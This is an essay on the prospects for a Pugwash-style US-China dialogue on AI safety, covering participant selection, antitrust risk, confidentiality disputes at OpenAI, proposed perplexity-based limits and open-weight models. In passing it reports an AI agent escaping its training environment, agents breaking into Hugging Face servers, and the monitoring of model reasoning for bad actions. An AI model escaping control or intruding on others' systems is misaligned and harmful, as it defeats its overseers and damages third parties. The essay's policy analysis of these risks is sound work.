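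Younger researchers have less of this shared background. According to The Economist, about a third of NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree had stayed in China in 2019, compared with 68% in 2025. Stanford HAI finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. In a June 2026 study for the Hoover Institution and Stanford, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart examined the 356 researchers credited on the main papers from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Of the 271 whose careers they could trace, 145 had worked and studied only at Chinese institutions. A dialogue that relies on old friendships will work best with people over forty, and it will have to help younger participants form their own.

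Joint research is the other main tie. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., April 2025) reported that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries. It also found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner on AI safety papers with American authors, and kept that place through 2022, the last year with complete data. Most of these papers had no foreign co-author.

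Some of the team work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the IDAIS meetings, so they have an interest in showing that cooperation is normal. Other counts support their finding, though. Metz and Tan (2025), in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, cite an analysis by the company alphaXiv that also finds the United States and China have collaborated more than any other two countries since 2018. Microsoft alone shared credit with Chinese organisations on at least 92 important papers. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) estimates that work between the two countries makes up about 12.4% of all international collaboration in AI.

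American and Chinese laboratories collaborate on a small share of AI papers, even if that share is the highest of any pair of countries. Knight's *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, written for WIRED, found that they had worked together on 141 of the 2025 papers, or just under 3%. The year before, they had worked together on 134 of 4,497, almost exactly 3%. Collaboration with the United States also matters less to China than it did. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), which covers papers up to 2021, finds that a growing share of American papers had Chinese co-authors, while the share of Chinese papers with American co-authors had slipped since 2017. That share probably fell because China's total output grew faster than its joint work with American researchers.

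A joint paper is also weak evidence that two people could discuss a dangerous capability. Co-authors learn whether the other person is careful and honest, but a paper on image recognition doesn't require either of them to reveal anything an employer would rather keep private. The shared venues are fragile too. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported that NeurIPS caused an uproar in March 2026 by announcing that it would not review or publish papers from institutions under US sanctions.

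### How many people would have to be in the room

The size of the field may not matter much if only a few organisations build frontier models, because the number of relevant people could then be small.

Organizers could start with the American and Chinese companies that had at least three models on the AI Index's list for 2025. The American ones are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The Chinese ones are Alibaba, DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI. These ten are still a reasonable list in late 2026, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models and the best Chinese models are some months behind.

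Perhaps four people in each company could change a decision about what to train, test or release: the chief executive, the chief scientist, the head of large-model training, and the head of safety testing. That makes 40 people across the ten companies, or 12 in the leading three. Adding two influential directors or investors per company brings the total for all ten to 60, slightly fewer than the 64 people who attended the Pugwash conference at Dubrovnik in 1963. A meeting of 22, the size of the first conference, would have room for two people from each company and two hosts.

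The number of people with detailed technical knowledge is larger but still manageable. Johnston and Zegart found 31 people who had worked on all seven of DeepSeek's main papers, and this group stayed the same size while the pool of authors grew from 223 to 356 in a year. If each of the ten companies had a core of 31, the total would be 310, fewer than the roughly 430 people who attended Pugwash conferences in the first decade. The larger American companies may well have bigger cores, so 310 is probably an underestimate.

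Four people per company is a guess, but only a much larger number would make the group too large to meet. The harder problem is that these people can't act alone. A chief scientist who comes home convinced that a training method is dangerous still has to persuade colleagues to give it up while competitors use it. The list also goes out of date quickly as people change employers. Metz and Tan report, for example, that the researcher Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google in 2025, partly because he objected to Anthropic executives' public statements about China.

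The comparison with 1957 is also limited because none of the 22 scientists in Nova Scotia ran a weapons programme. Pugwash invited people whom governments might listen to, while the meeting of 40 would bring in the decision-makers themselves. An AI dialogue could invite either group.

### Eminent outsiders or laboratory insiders

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao are the nearest equivalents to the physicists who met at Pugwash in 1957. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Hinton also has a Nobel Prize. Hinton left Google in 2023 and is an emeritus professor in Toronto. Bengio is a professor in Montreal, and Yao is a dean at Tsinghua who previously taught at Princeton. None of them needs a company's permission to criticise it, and government ministers would probably agree to speak with them.

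The drawback of inviting people like them is that they see less of the newest systems than the developers do. According to Stanford HAI, companies released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts about several of their largest models, such as the amount of training data. The most advanced models may not be public at all.

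An outsider can still learn a lot. Rotblat left the bomb project in 1944, but a decade later he worked out from published fallout measurements that the new hydrogen bomb was much dirtier than the US government had implied. Similarly, an outside scientist today can test a released AI model, but not one that a company is still training.

Current laboratory leaders have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They know what their newest models can do, and they can order a test or delay a release the following week. But they owe their employers confidentiality, and an American chief executive has commercial reasons to be guarded with another American chief executive, even when nobody from China is present. Outsiders may also assume, sometimes correctly, that a company's leader is arguing for whatever rules would suit the company. Senior executives are also busy, so after the first meeting they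 may send someone from the policy department.

IDAIS has mostly chosen eminent outsiders, especially from the West. It lists 47 signatories to its statements, most of them professors or heads of research institutes. Only four worked at one of the ten companies, three of them at Chinese companies: Zhipu's chief executive and chief scientist, and ByteDance's head of research. The only one from an American company was Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic who is also a professor at New York University.

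At its meetings in Beijing in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025, IDAIS had the scientists agree on a statement first and then present it to Chinese officials and executives. This helps keep the discussion frank. But most of the executives had no part in writing the statement, so they have less reason to defend it inside their companies.

Some critics want a wider range of participants instead. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that a handful of states, companies and well-known technologists dominate high-level meetings on AI, and calls for more disciplines and countries to be included. It also warns that some scientists have political biases of their own. Wider participation probably helps a public report, which needs many countries to accept it. It would help a private meeting less, because each extra guest makes it a little harder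 to speak freely and leaves less time for everyone else.

Pugwash's record supports choosing people with ties to both groups, such as Jerome Wiesner, who was a university scientist and a presidential adviser. His closest equivalents in AI are senior researchers who hold a university post and report to a company's leadership, such as Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist and a professor at Tsinghua. If the aim is to change what companies do, such people should fill most of the seats. Eminent scientists of Hinton's generation can then host the meetings, because rivals are more likely to accept their invitations, and take the results to governments. If the aim is only to persuade governments, the eminent scientists may be enough.

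A poor choice of participants should become apparent within two or three meetings. If a group has too many outsiders, its statements will repeat published papers, the same people will sign them each time, and no company will be able to name a test or policy it changed as a result. If the group has too many executives, they will start sending deputies and lawyers in their place, and the discussion will repeat the companies' public positions. Organisers can check for both problems by asking each participant, a few months after a meeting, whom they briefed and what that person did.

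A new dialogue could change its participants from one meeting to the next, as Pugwash did, but each change reduces the trust that builds when the same people meet repeatedly. A safer approach is to keep a core of perhaps ten people for several years and change the others.

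## Working with knowledge that companies own

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop American nuclear tests for a year if the Soviet Union stopped too, and that autumn the tests ceased. Some weapons scientists fought the decision, but they had to obey it because the government owned the laboratories, the bombs and the secrets. Companies such as DuPont and General Electric had built much of the nuclear industry, but they worked under government contracts and the government was their only customer, so a scientist who persuaded the president did not also have to persuade the companies.

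Edelman said in the Brookings podcast of July 2026 that "there is no state monopoly on AI". He also pointed out that when diplomats call a meeting intergovernmental, they generally mean that companies are not invited. Official talks can therefore leave out the people who know most about the technology.

### Two parties to persuade

Participants in a dialogue on AI have to persuade companies as well as governments, because neither can do much alone. A government that concluded a training method was dangerous would need a new law or an existing legal power to stop companies from using it, and would rely on the companies to tell it who was using the method. A company that reached the same conclusion could stop using the method the next day, but its competitors could continue.

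Stopping also costs money, and the cost depends on what competitors do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company expects a two-month delay to a model to save it $500 million in accident costs. If its competitors delay too, it loses $200 million in sales. If they don't, its customers leave and it loses $1 billion. The company therefore comes out $300 million ahead if everyone delays but $500 million behind if it delays alone. A scientist who comes home from a dialogue with better evidence of the danger may raise the company's estimate of the accident costs. But unless the evidence is overwhelming, the company will still want an agreement or a law that binds its competitors.

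Companies sometimes pause work on their own. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

Many people inside the companies see the same problem. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI research that AI itself carries out. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and chief science officer of Anthropic.

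Investors add to the pressure, and they would not normally attend a scientists' dialogue. They have bought shares at prices that assume rapid growth, so an executive who delays a model has to answer to them. A board may be unable to resist them even when its legal duty is not to them. In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within a week, after Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire him and nearly all the staff threatened to follow. The board had not dismissed him over a delay, so the case does not directly test restraint, but it suggests that a dialogue might persuade a company's directors without changing what the company does.

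### Agreements between competitors

The companies could avoid the disadvantage of slowing down alone by agreeing to slow down together, but competition law may forbid it. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these outright, including most agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge others by weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A pact to delay new models resembles a limit on output, so courts might condemn it outright.

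The question reached a court in September 2026. On the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together for safety. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued six days later on behalf of all paying subscribers. They argue that a joint slowdown gives customers less for their money, but they don't object to any company slowing down on its own.

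The plaintiffs built their case on an essay and some public replies, and they also cite the July employee statement as an early step in the alleged coordination. If they can use a public appeal to the government as evidence, a series of private meetings between the same companies' scientists would give them more to cite. A court may well reject the suit, since agreeing with an essay is not the same as making a deal, but a company's lawyers will also consider the risk of being sued at all.

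Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety and said that the argument should be made to Congress. An AI company could argue instead that it needs a common standard to compete on safe products, which courts view more favourably. But a standard that no one trains a stronger model yet may be hard to distinguish from an agreement to slow down.

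Amodei had foreseen the problem. In his essay, he asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from competition law so that they could slow down together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that large companies were using safety to keep smaller ones out. That suspicion is more plausible for expensive safeguards, which would be hardest on small companies, than for a limit on the strongest models, which would hold back the leaders and let others catch up.

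Lawyers disagree about whether the companies need an exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked contributors whether existing law can already recognise genuine, narrow cooperation on safety or whether the agencies should issue clearer guidance. Guidance would probably help a dialogue more than a broad exemption would, because scientists mainly need to know which subjects they can safely discuss.

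The Pugwash model has one legal advantage here. Under the American Noerr–Pennington doctrine, competitors may jointly ask the government for a rule even if it would reduce competition. Company scientists who jointly recommend a rule to their governments therefore face much less legal risk than those who agree on what their companies will do. The doctrine would not protect a side agreement to act as if the rule were already in force. An organiser should have a competition lawyer approve the agenda and keep prices, customers and release dates off it.

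### Confidentiality and the OpenAI dismissals

State secrecy limited what Pugwash's participants could discuss, but weapons scientists could at least rely on official classifications to know what was secret. A company's confidentiality agreement can cover almost anything of commercial value, and an employee may have to guess where it ends. The usual penalties for a breach are dismissal, a lawsuit, or both. In a dialogue with Chinese scientists, an employee also risks prosecution, because giving away trade secrets to benefit a foreign government is a federal crime in the United States.

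Companies have used such agreements to silence criticism as well as to protect designs. In 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, reported that OpenAI's terms for departing employees forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares probably worth millions of dollars. OpenAI dropped the terms after Piper's report. Weeks later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for protection from retaliation. They said that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

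Around 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, which is close to what Pugwash participants did. Current models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, so people can read it and look for signs of bad behaviour, but newer designs may make it harder to follow.

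In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that none of them exceeded the mandate of their job. Balesni had discussed the cross-company work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate how some of its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR.

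OpenAI told Wang it dismissed her over her access to an executive's email. She says the company had given her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to a news site. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

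OpenAI disputes this. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several violations, but gave no details. OpenAI did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

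An outsider cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it could not publish without discussing individual employees. If so, the case shows only that safety researchers must follow the same information rules as everyone else. If the researchers are right, even the knowledge and apparent support of senior executives did not protect a man negotiating with other companies.

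The case is worrying for dialogues on either account. The three researchers could defend themselves by saying that contact with outsiders was part of their work. A Pugwash participant attends a private meeting as an individual, and so would lack that defence if their employer later objected to something said there.

Company employees can still state opinions in public. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 signatories of the July statement worked at OpenAI. But the statement contained nothing about how any company builds its models. A useful technical dialogue would also need facts, such as whether a new training method has made a model harder to monitor. An organiser should therefore ask each company for written permission that lists the subjects its employee may discuss and names the person who clears papers. Korbak and colleagues similarly ask OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may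 work with outside safety organisations.

### What a discussion can give away

Companies have a reason for caution besides embarrassment. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) warn in *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers, that participants might spread knowledge of how to build stronger models. They see three possible harms. Institutions that fear such leaks may refuse to send anyone. The leading developers may progress faster, which leaves less time to prepare. And more groups may learn how to build powerful systems, so that any later agreement needs more signatories and at least one developer is more likely to be reckless.

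Guest and colleagues suggest a rule against sharing technical specifics, choosing participants who are likely to keep it, and concentrating on conceptual questions. This advice is sensible, but it limits what scientists can discuss about safety. The test ban scientists could discuss seismometers in detail without revealing how to build a bomb, because detecting an explosion is a separate science from causing one. AI safety cannot be separated in this way from building AI. Scientists who want to explain why a new kind of model is hard to monitor may have to explain how it works, which could help a competitor build one.

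The alleged Astra leak shows how this can happen. The article was about a supposed new design that was harder to monitor, so it concerned both safety and OpenAI's technology. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say it damaged their attempt to get companies to limit such designs. Even a hint can be valuable. If a laboratory has ten ideas for improving a model and learns which one worked for a competitor, it can skip the other nine.

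Companies can share measurements of what a model does more safely than the method used to produce the model. A participant could report that monitors caught 90% of planted bad actions in an older model but 60% in a newer one, without giving the reason for the decline. Colleagues from other companies could then check for the same decline in their own models. They would learn roughly how bad the problem is, which is enough to decide whether to act. Some questions, such as how to fix it, would still need a smaller group with a formal secrecy agreement.

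Companies do lose from such sharing, but they sometimes accept the loss. When Pachocki published measurements of OpenAI's models in November 2026, he acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify this. Mowshowitz quotes the passage with approval in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

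### What the laboratories have proposed to each other

Pachocki's measurements opened an unusually direct exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic. He wanted companies to compare their models by how well they predict text after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. The text comes in small pieces called tokens, and the model gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, and the text has *N* tokens, then

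loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N), and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, the same as picking at random from eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based on this and other measurements, and that each company promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

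On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They argued that cautious companies would otherwise fall behind. As Constantin notes, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

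Four days later, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that companies must not let AI improve itself without human oversight, and he called loss an excellent research tool, but he thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, because it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success. It is also easy to game, and a company that reached the limit would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning instead.

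Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence on how much a perplexity limit would achieve. He compared models whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on a general index of capability rose 52% as fast as those of the best such models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the best models gained ten points in a year, a model held at the limit would gain about five. Ivanov infers that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. He doubts that the figure applies neatly to the leading companies, which would have a strong incentive to find other improvements under a limit. The estimate supports Kaplan's objection, though a halving would still be a very large effect.

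This is the kind of work that Pugwash scientists did on seismic stations. One company proposed a measurement, and the other explained how it could fail. The exchange took less than two weeks and happened in public, without an organiser or a private meeting. So competition doesn't prevent companies from discussing restraint with each other, and a new dialogue that only brought these two together would add little.

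The exchange involves only two companies, both American, that had already said they want a coordinated slowdown. Neither has promised to stop at any particular number. Each company would adopt the limits separately, which may help in court, but the September plaintiffs would presumably call separate adoption an agreement too.

The companies have at least begun to let outsiders examine their work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to have evaluators from several independent organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Altman made a similar promise on 12 September, the day he endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Such evaluators could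 confirm to other companies that a developer was keeping to a limit, without revealing its methods.

### Whether governments are taking control

AI would become more like nuclear weapons if governments took control of the most dangerous knowledge. Suppose an unreleased model found a weakness in the encryption that protects banks and armed forces. The model's developer would have good reason to tell the government first, and a security agency might well ask the company to stop the research or continue it only under supervision.

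Even that would be very different from 1957, because the government would depend on the company to report what it had found, whereas nuclear weapons scientists in the 1950s worked on secrets that the government already owned. The secret might also be short-lived, because a competitor with a similar model could find the same weakness.

Altman and Brockman expect governments to become more involved. They write that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, which they consider vital to security. But the Trump administration's hostility to an exemption from competition law suggests it sees the companies as businesses to keep in check, at least on this subject. A government can take control of a particular discovery without taking responsibility for how fast the whole technology develops.

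The Chinese state was closer to the country's AI developers from the start. Guest and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the Chinese government probably had more political influence over universities and companies than the American government did. Their main example was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a publicly funded developer with partly official status. That example is dated, because companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now build China's leading models, but the government can still influence private companies. Guest and colleagues compare this difference in political influence to a similar imbalance between Soviet and American participants at Pugwash.

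The second condition therefore holds better for China than for the United States. A Chinese scientist who persuades officials in Beijing has a fair chance of affecting what Chinese companies do. An American scientist who persuades the White House may find that it has no suitable law or does not want one, and the scientist still has to persuade several chief executives. A dialogue that sends its results only to governments would probably get a more complete response from China than from the United States. Chinese participants could see this as American bad faith, so organisers should explain at the first meeting what each person can and can't deliver.

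If the American government took control, organisers would know better whom to persuade, but they would find it harder to hold the meeting. Researchers on sensitive projects would need official permission to travel or speak, and a security agency would be unlikely to let them discuss their work frankly with Chinese colleagues. Pugwash was able to operate under state secrecy partly because many of its Western participants had left weapons work and could rely on published science. AI has plenty of independent scientists, but they would fall further behind as more of the research became secret.

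### Company scientists as advisers

Pachocki and Kaplan are the closest equivalents to Jerome Wiesner inside a company. They understand the newest models and can speak to their chief executives without an appointment. Both had signed a public request for ways to slow down before either published his company's figures. If a dialogue convinced them that some line of research was too dangerous, their companies' leaders would very likely hear the argument within a day or two.

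Company scientists would be less convincing to a government. Wiesner had no financial stake in making bombs, while a senior company scientist may become much richer if competitors slow down or a rule favors the company. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, gave this as one reason for wanting to work at a nonprofit, writing that warnings about AI "are often dismissed as hype when they come from industry" (Fortune, 2024). He also said that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could publish. The administration's talk of moats suggests that officials have not become more trusting since.

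A company scientist with written permission, a list of approved subjects and a manager waiting for a report would in some ways resemble a Soviet delegate to Pugwash. Other participants would have to work out which remarks were the scientist's own and which were company policy. The missile defence case suggests that this handicap need not make the meetings ineffective. The Soviet delegates had little freedom to speak, but several went home persuaded and helped to persuade others. They could do so because their government wanted them at the meetings and listened to them afterwards.

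Company scientists can advise their own companies after Pugwash-style meetings, provided that senior management sent them and expects a report. Junior researchers who attend on their own initiative would take a large personal risk and have little influence when they returned. Governments will need to hear the same conclusions from scientists who own no shares in the companies, and will believe those scientists only if the companies have let them see enough to judge for themselves.

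## Deciding which countries must take part

American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the text of the test ban treaty in Moscow in July 1963, in less than two weeks. The small number of parties helped. Two parties have one relationship to manage, but five have ten, and any one of the five can hold up the rest. The United States and the Soviet Union also owned nearly all the world's nuclear weapons, so an agreement between them covered most of the danger.

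The treaty still lacked two important countries. France, which had tested a bomb in 1960, refused to sign. China also refused, and tested its own bomb in October 1964. Kennedy had told his envoy in Moscow to ask Khrushchev about limiting the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Even so, fallout dropped sharply after 1963, because the largest testers had stopped testing in the atmosphere.

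Neutral countries also helped. In April 1962 eight nonaligned governments, including Sweden and India, proposed an international commission of scientists to examine suspicious tremors. Austria and Yugoslavia hosted Pugwash conferences, and the talks that produced the ABM Treaty alternated between Helsinki and Vienna.

Bargaining was simple because two governments could remove most of the danger themselves, and everyone else would have needed years to bring it back. "Two blocs" is therefore too strict a description of the conditions required.

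### How far AI has two sides

The United States leads in AI and China is clearly second. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. The best Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from American organisations in 2025 and 30 from Chinese ones (reported by Caixin Global, 2026).

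The French company Mistral shows roughly how far behind a third country might be. Its Medium 3 model, released in May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index. That was about level with an Anthropic model from the previous October and four points below a model that Alibaba had released a week earlier. The score is imprecise and now old, but it suggests a delay of months, whereas China tested its first nuclear bomb 15 years after the Soviet Union did.

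Estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI differ because they measure different things. Stanford HAI put the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7% in early 2026, down from at least 17.5 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The gap is also small in blind comparisons, where users choose between two anonymous answers. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* puts the American lead at 27.7 points on the Elo scale used for chess players. Under the usual formula, a lead of *d* points gives a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so users would prefer the American model about 54% of the time. On expert tasks the lead was 46.3 points, or a win rate of about 57%.

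Harder tests show a wider gap. The Decoder reported that US government testers placed DeepSeek's V4 model level with an American model released eight months earlier, and thought the gap was growing. In a joint British and American study in July 2026 of cyberattack skills, which worry governments most, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

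A gap of that size may not last long. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot introduced in October, scored 95% on another cyber test, up from 58% for K3. Because the tests differ, the results don't show that Moonshot has caught up, but they do suggest that organisers should not assume, when choosing participants, that only American companies will have dangerous systems.

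### Models that nobody can recall

Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, which means its developer has published the trained parameters, or weights, and anyone with suitable computers can run or change it. Moonshot posted the weights on 4 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The model's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each, about the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips. A laptop couldn't run it, but a university or medium-sized company in almost any country could.

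If the United States and China decided that a published AI model was too dangerous, they could order their own companies to stop offering it, but they could not delete the copies already downloaded. An agreement between the two countries can therefore cover only models that developers have not yet published.

Participants would have little time to respond to a dangerous new AI ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Epoch AI puts the average delay since January 2026 at four months. If a closed model shows a new and dangerous ability on the day of its release, an open-weight model might have the same ability three or four months later, and a dialogue that meets twice a year might not meet in between. Developers could give more warning by sharing what they see in unreleased models. Organisers also need a way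 to call a small group together at short notice.

Persuading developers to keep their weights private would be difficult because publishing them makes commercial sense. Three days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the company had run out of computing capacity to meet demand and stopped taking new subscribers. Krywko (2026) explains in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other organisations run the model on their own machines, so it can spread further than Moonshot's computers would allow. American companies publish weights too, including Amazon, whose Ergo model Raschka puts 177 days behind the frontier.

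Governments have been reluctant to intervene. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, says the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model and released everything, including the data. Switzerland would be a natural host for a dialogue, but it has a stake in what the dialogue recommends about open models.

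### Starting with two countries

The case for starting with the United States and China is that a safeguard adopted by only one would achieve little. If American companies restricted access to their most capable models and Chinese companies published equivalent ones, criminals would use the Chinese models. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Carnegie Endowment, May 2026), Singer proposed that the two countries begin by discussing how to test models for extreme risks. He accepted that some measures, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, must be global, but thought the two countries had to lay the foundation.

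Some Chinese experts agree. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a survey of Chinese commentary on the May summit, describes an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. The essay argues that only China and the United States have the capacity and convening power to lead the world towards effective rules.

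The same survey quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who wants AI governance to include developing countries and warns against a closed club of a few technological powers. She suggests that China and the United States exchange information on safety incidents and methods of testing models, provided that China does not have to accept rules written in Washington. But she objects to the two of them settling matters for everyone else.

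Beijing has a diplomatic reason to agree with Cai. It presents itself as a voice for developing countries, and Geopolitechs notes that a "G2" of the two powers would make this harder. But her argument also has a practical basis, because anyone can run a published model on a server in a third country, and only that country's authorities can shut the server down. The nuclear precedent supports her too. American and Soviet negotiators drafted much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves before opening it to others, and India still refuses to sign it because it considers the treaty discriminatory.

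Taiwan is an even harder case. Its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so an agreement that relied on counting chips would probably need Taiwan's help. Feifei Hung points out in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Taiwan has no seat in negotiations that affect its future. The organizers of a private meeting could in principle invite a Taiwanese engineer as an individual, though Beijing might still object.

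Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University offers a sensible compromise on control of nuclear weapons. China and the United States have already agreed that people must keep that control. He would extend the agreement first to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and then to the United Nations. Scientists could likewise agree on a testing method in a small group and then bring in others, provided that outsiders see the method while it can still be changed.

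### How independent the participants are

Chinese participants tend to be closer to their government than American ones. Fu Ying, one of the best-known Chinese advocates of cooperation on catastrophic AI risks, is a former vice foreign minister. Universities and the main think tanks depend on the state, and professors who criticised national policy in front of foreigners could damage their careers. Soviet scientists at Pugwash were in much the same position.

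Geopolitechs, whose author has taken part in unofficial talks, says Chinese participants dwell on American chip restrictions and on problems that already exist, such as harmful content and copyright. They ask why a country without a basic federal AI law should lead the conversation on safety. The Americans reply that California has an AI law, and they would rather discuss catastrophic risks and loss of control. The Chinese participants' concerns are close to official priorities, so a listener can't tell whether they hold these views themselves or are repeating their government's. This limits what organisers can learn from a frank discussion.

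Measurements are less of a problem, because other people can check them. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab tested models for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's. This is useful to know even if the lab works closely with officials.

Closeness to the state also helps messages reach officials. A Chinese participant's report will probably reach an official who works on the subject, while an American professor may have nobody to send one to. In September 2026, the former US diplomat Jay Kimmel urged governments to ask outside experts for what they need and to get closer to the unofficial dialogues. An organiser can help by finding, before the first meeting, an American official who agrees to hear the results.

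### Travel and suspicion

China now makes it hard for its AI researchers to go abroad. On 15 September 2026 it introduced exit bans for people who endanger "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said the authorities could define the offences loosely. Leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek already needed permission to travel, and some executives' spouses and children now need it too, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by the Korean journalist 정 (2026) in *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*. 정 adds that China has long restricted university researchers and nuclear scientists.

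*Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reports that the travel limits appear to be aimed at preventing foreign companies from poaching talent. The limits also let officials veto who attends a meeting abroad, so an organiser who invites five Chinese engineers may get only the two the state approves.

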